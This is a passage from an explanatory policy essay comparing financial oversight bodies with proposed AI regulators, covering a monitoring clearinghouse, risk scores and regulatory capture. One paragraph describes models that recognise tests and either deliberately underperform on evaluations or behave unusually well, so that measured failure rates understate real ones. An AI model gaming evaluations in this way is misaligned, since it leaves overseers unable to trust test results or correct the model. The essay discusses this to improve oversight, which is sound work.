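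Credit rating agencies show why it matters who pays for testing. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies helped banks design securities that would earn high ratings. An AI company that hires its own auditor, as the White House accord allows, could switch auditors after a harsh report, and even an unpaid evaluator may worry about losing access.

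### A stability board and an industry regulator

Interest in using financial oversight as a model for AI governance began well before Mehta's paper. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed new international bodies for AI, including a Geotechnology Stability Board based on the Financial Stability Board. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, described the board's purpose as finding and reducing global risks early without stifling growth. It paired the board with a UN-convened scientific panel on AI that would give governments a shared set of facts.

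Events in the United States have since given little support to Eurasia Group's belief that such a body could be largely apolitical, as it thought financial stability bodies were. Successive administrations have rewritten the rules for designating firms, and the Treasury has twice made deep cuts to its research office. The Financial Stability Board can recommend standards but relies on its members to adopt them.

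The existing board has since taken up AI's effects on finance, though the 2023 proposal covered its effects on everything else too. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about the risks of frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), published on August 31. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey ranked AI-related cyber risk above other threats to global finance. Bailey wanted firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once or in technology that they share.

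AI companies have shown more interest in a different financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund this private body and generally have to join it. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them, and the SEC supervises it. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a similar body to examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) later reported a name for the body and said the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

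The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that how well such a regulator works would depend on details still under discussion. The most important detail is probably whether membership is mandatory for companies. FINRA has authority because a broker it expels can lose its business. A body that AI companies can leave would be more like the SEC's failed voluntary programme for investment banks.

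### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's books have to balance, and if it hides a loan, an examiner may find it in the lender's records. AI has no such check, as Mehta acknowledges, because no second set of records shows how capable or safe a model is. Computing power comes closest, since purchases of chips and electricity can be checked against bills, but it is only one of the three factors in ECAR. Banks' records were also less reliable in 2008 than they looked. Bankers with full access to Lehman's books could not agree on what its property was worth. The difference between finance and AI is therefore large, but it is one of degree.

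Lenders and shareholders also reprice a bank's risk every day. AI companies can have share prices too, but these mostly reflect expected profits, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares. Lacking this signal may matter less than it seems, since measures based on share prices gave little early warning of the 2008 crisis.

AI's lack of a lender of last resort is more serious. A central bank can stop a run by lending, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. Officials can prepare narrower remedies, such as software repairs, backup systems and ways to cut off a model's access, but each works only in some emergencies. Mehta replies that this makes prevention more important, which is true, but it also means that a mistake in the preventive measures would do more harm than a mistake in setting a bank's capital ratio.

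Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did badly on evaluations, and a model could also behave unusually well. Suppose a model recognises 600 of 1,000 tasks as tests and follows the rules on all of them, but breaks the rules on 10 percent of the other 400. Testers would count 40 failures, or 4 percent, when the rate in real use would be 10 percent. Bankers also prepare for tests, but an examiner's scrutiny does not make a mortgage less likely to default. Testers can respond by studying a model's inner workings and monitoring its ordinary use, which is why Mehta gives more weight to testers with deeper access.

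AI also changes faster than the weaknesses that financial monitors track. Bank runs are quick, but the weaknesses behind the run on Silicon Valley Bank had built up over about two years, so supervisors had time to find them. An AI company can train a more capable model, or connect an existing one to new systems, within weeks. Mehta would therefore measure trends over weeks or a few quarters and tighten controls at once if a model crossed a danger threshold, but this avoids delay only for dangers that someone has already thought to test for.

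### Ratios that look exact

Mehta objects that these differences could leave regulators with ratios and tiers that look rigorous but give false assurance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their official stress test until the government took them over. An ARS of 0.76 could be just as misleading if it let a company deploy a model more widely, because nobody knows whether 0.75 is a safe threshold.

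Mehta answers that the scores are a first attempt at measurement, which a pilot should test and correct. The pilot would run exercises, such as a staged theft of a model, and record how fast people respond and whether they fix the problem. These exercises could show that the clearinghouse works, but showing that models with higher scores do less harm would require comparing scores with a record of later real incidents. Until that record exists, a high score is a poor reason to relax controls, though a low one is still a good reason to investigate a model.

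Requiring a company to make a numerical estimate of its model's reach still has some value, because the company must first list the systems the model can affect, and that list may be more useful than the estimate.

### Risks from the monitor itself

A monitoring agency can come to serve the industry it monitors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent heavily on lobbying while their regulator depended on Congress for its budget. Mehta suggests waiting periods before officials can take jobs at AI companies, public records of private meetings, and technical staff who can check companies' claims. Large companies may also welcome expensive rules that small rivals cannot afford. To prevent this, the strictest rules would apply only to the largest companies.

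The government could also misuse a clearinghouse that holds information on what every leading model can do. That information would be valuable to an intelligence agency, and officials could use the clearinghouse to demand hidden access to models or punish companies that displease them. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, and let companies challenge decisions in court. The clearinghouse's powers would expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

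That last safeguard, an expiry date, conflicts with the need to maintain monitoring capacity through quiet years. The House voted to abolish the Office of Financial Research in 2017, and the office survived because the Senate did not act. If its powers had been due to expire that year, the same inaction would have closed it. An expiry date protects the public from an abusive monitor but also makes a useful one easier to shut down. One compromise would be to set an expiry date only for the power to demand sensitive data and make the staff and basic reporting system permanent.

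Reports can also spread the danger they describe. Mehta's form calls for evidence that includes records of how an attack worked, so a thief who broke into the clearinghouse would get attack methods from across the industry. Mengesha suggests opening the library of scenarios to many people while restricting the response plans to those who need them. The clearinghouse could similarly tell every company that a type of safeguard has failed but give the attack method only to the people repairing it. Other companies would then know they had a problem but would have to find it in their own models without seeing the original attack.
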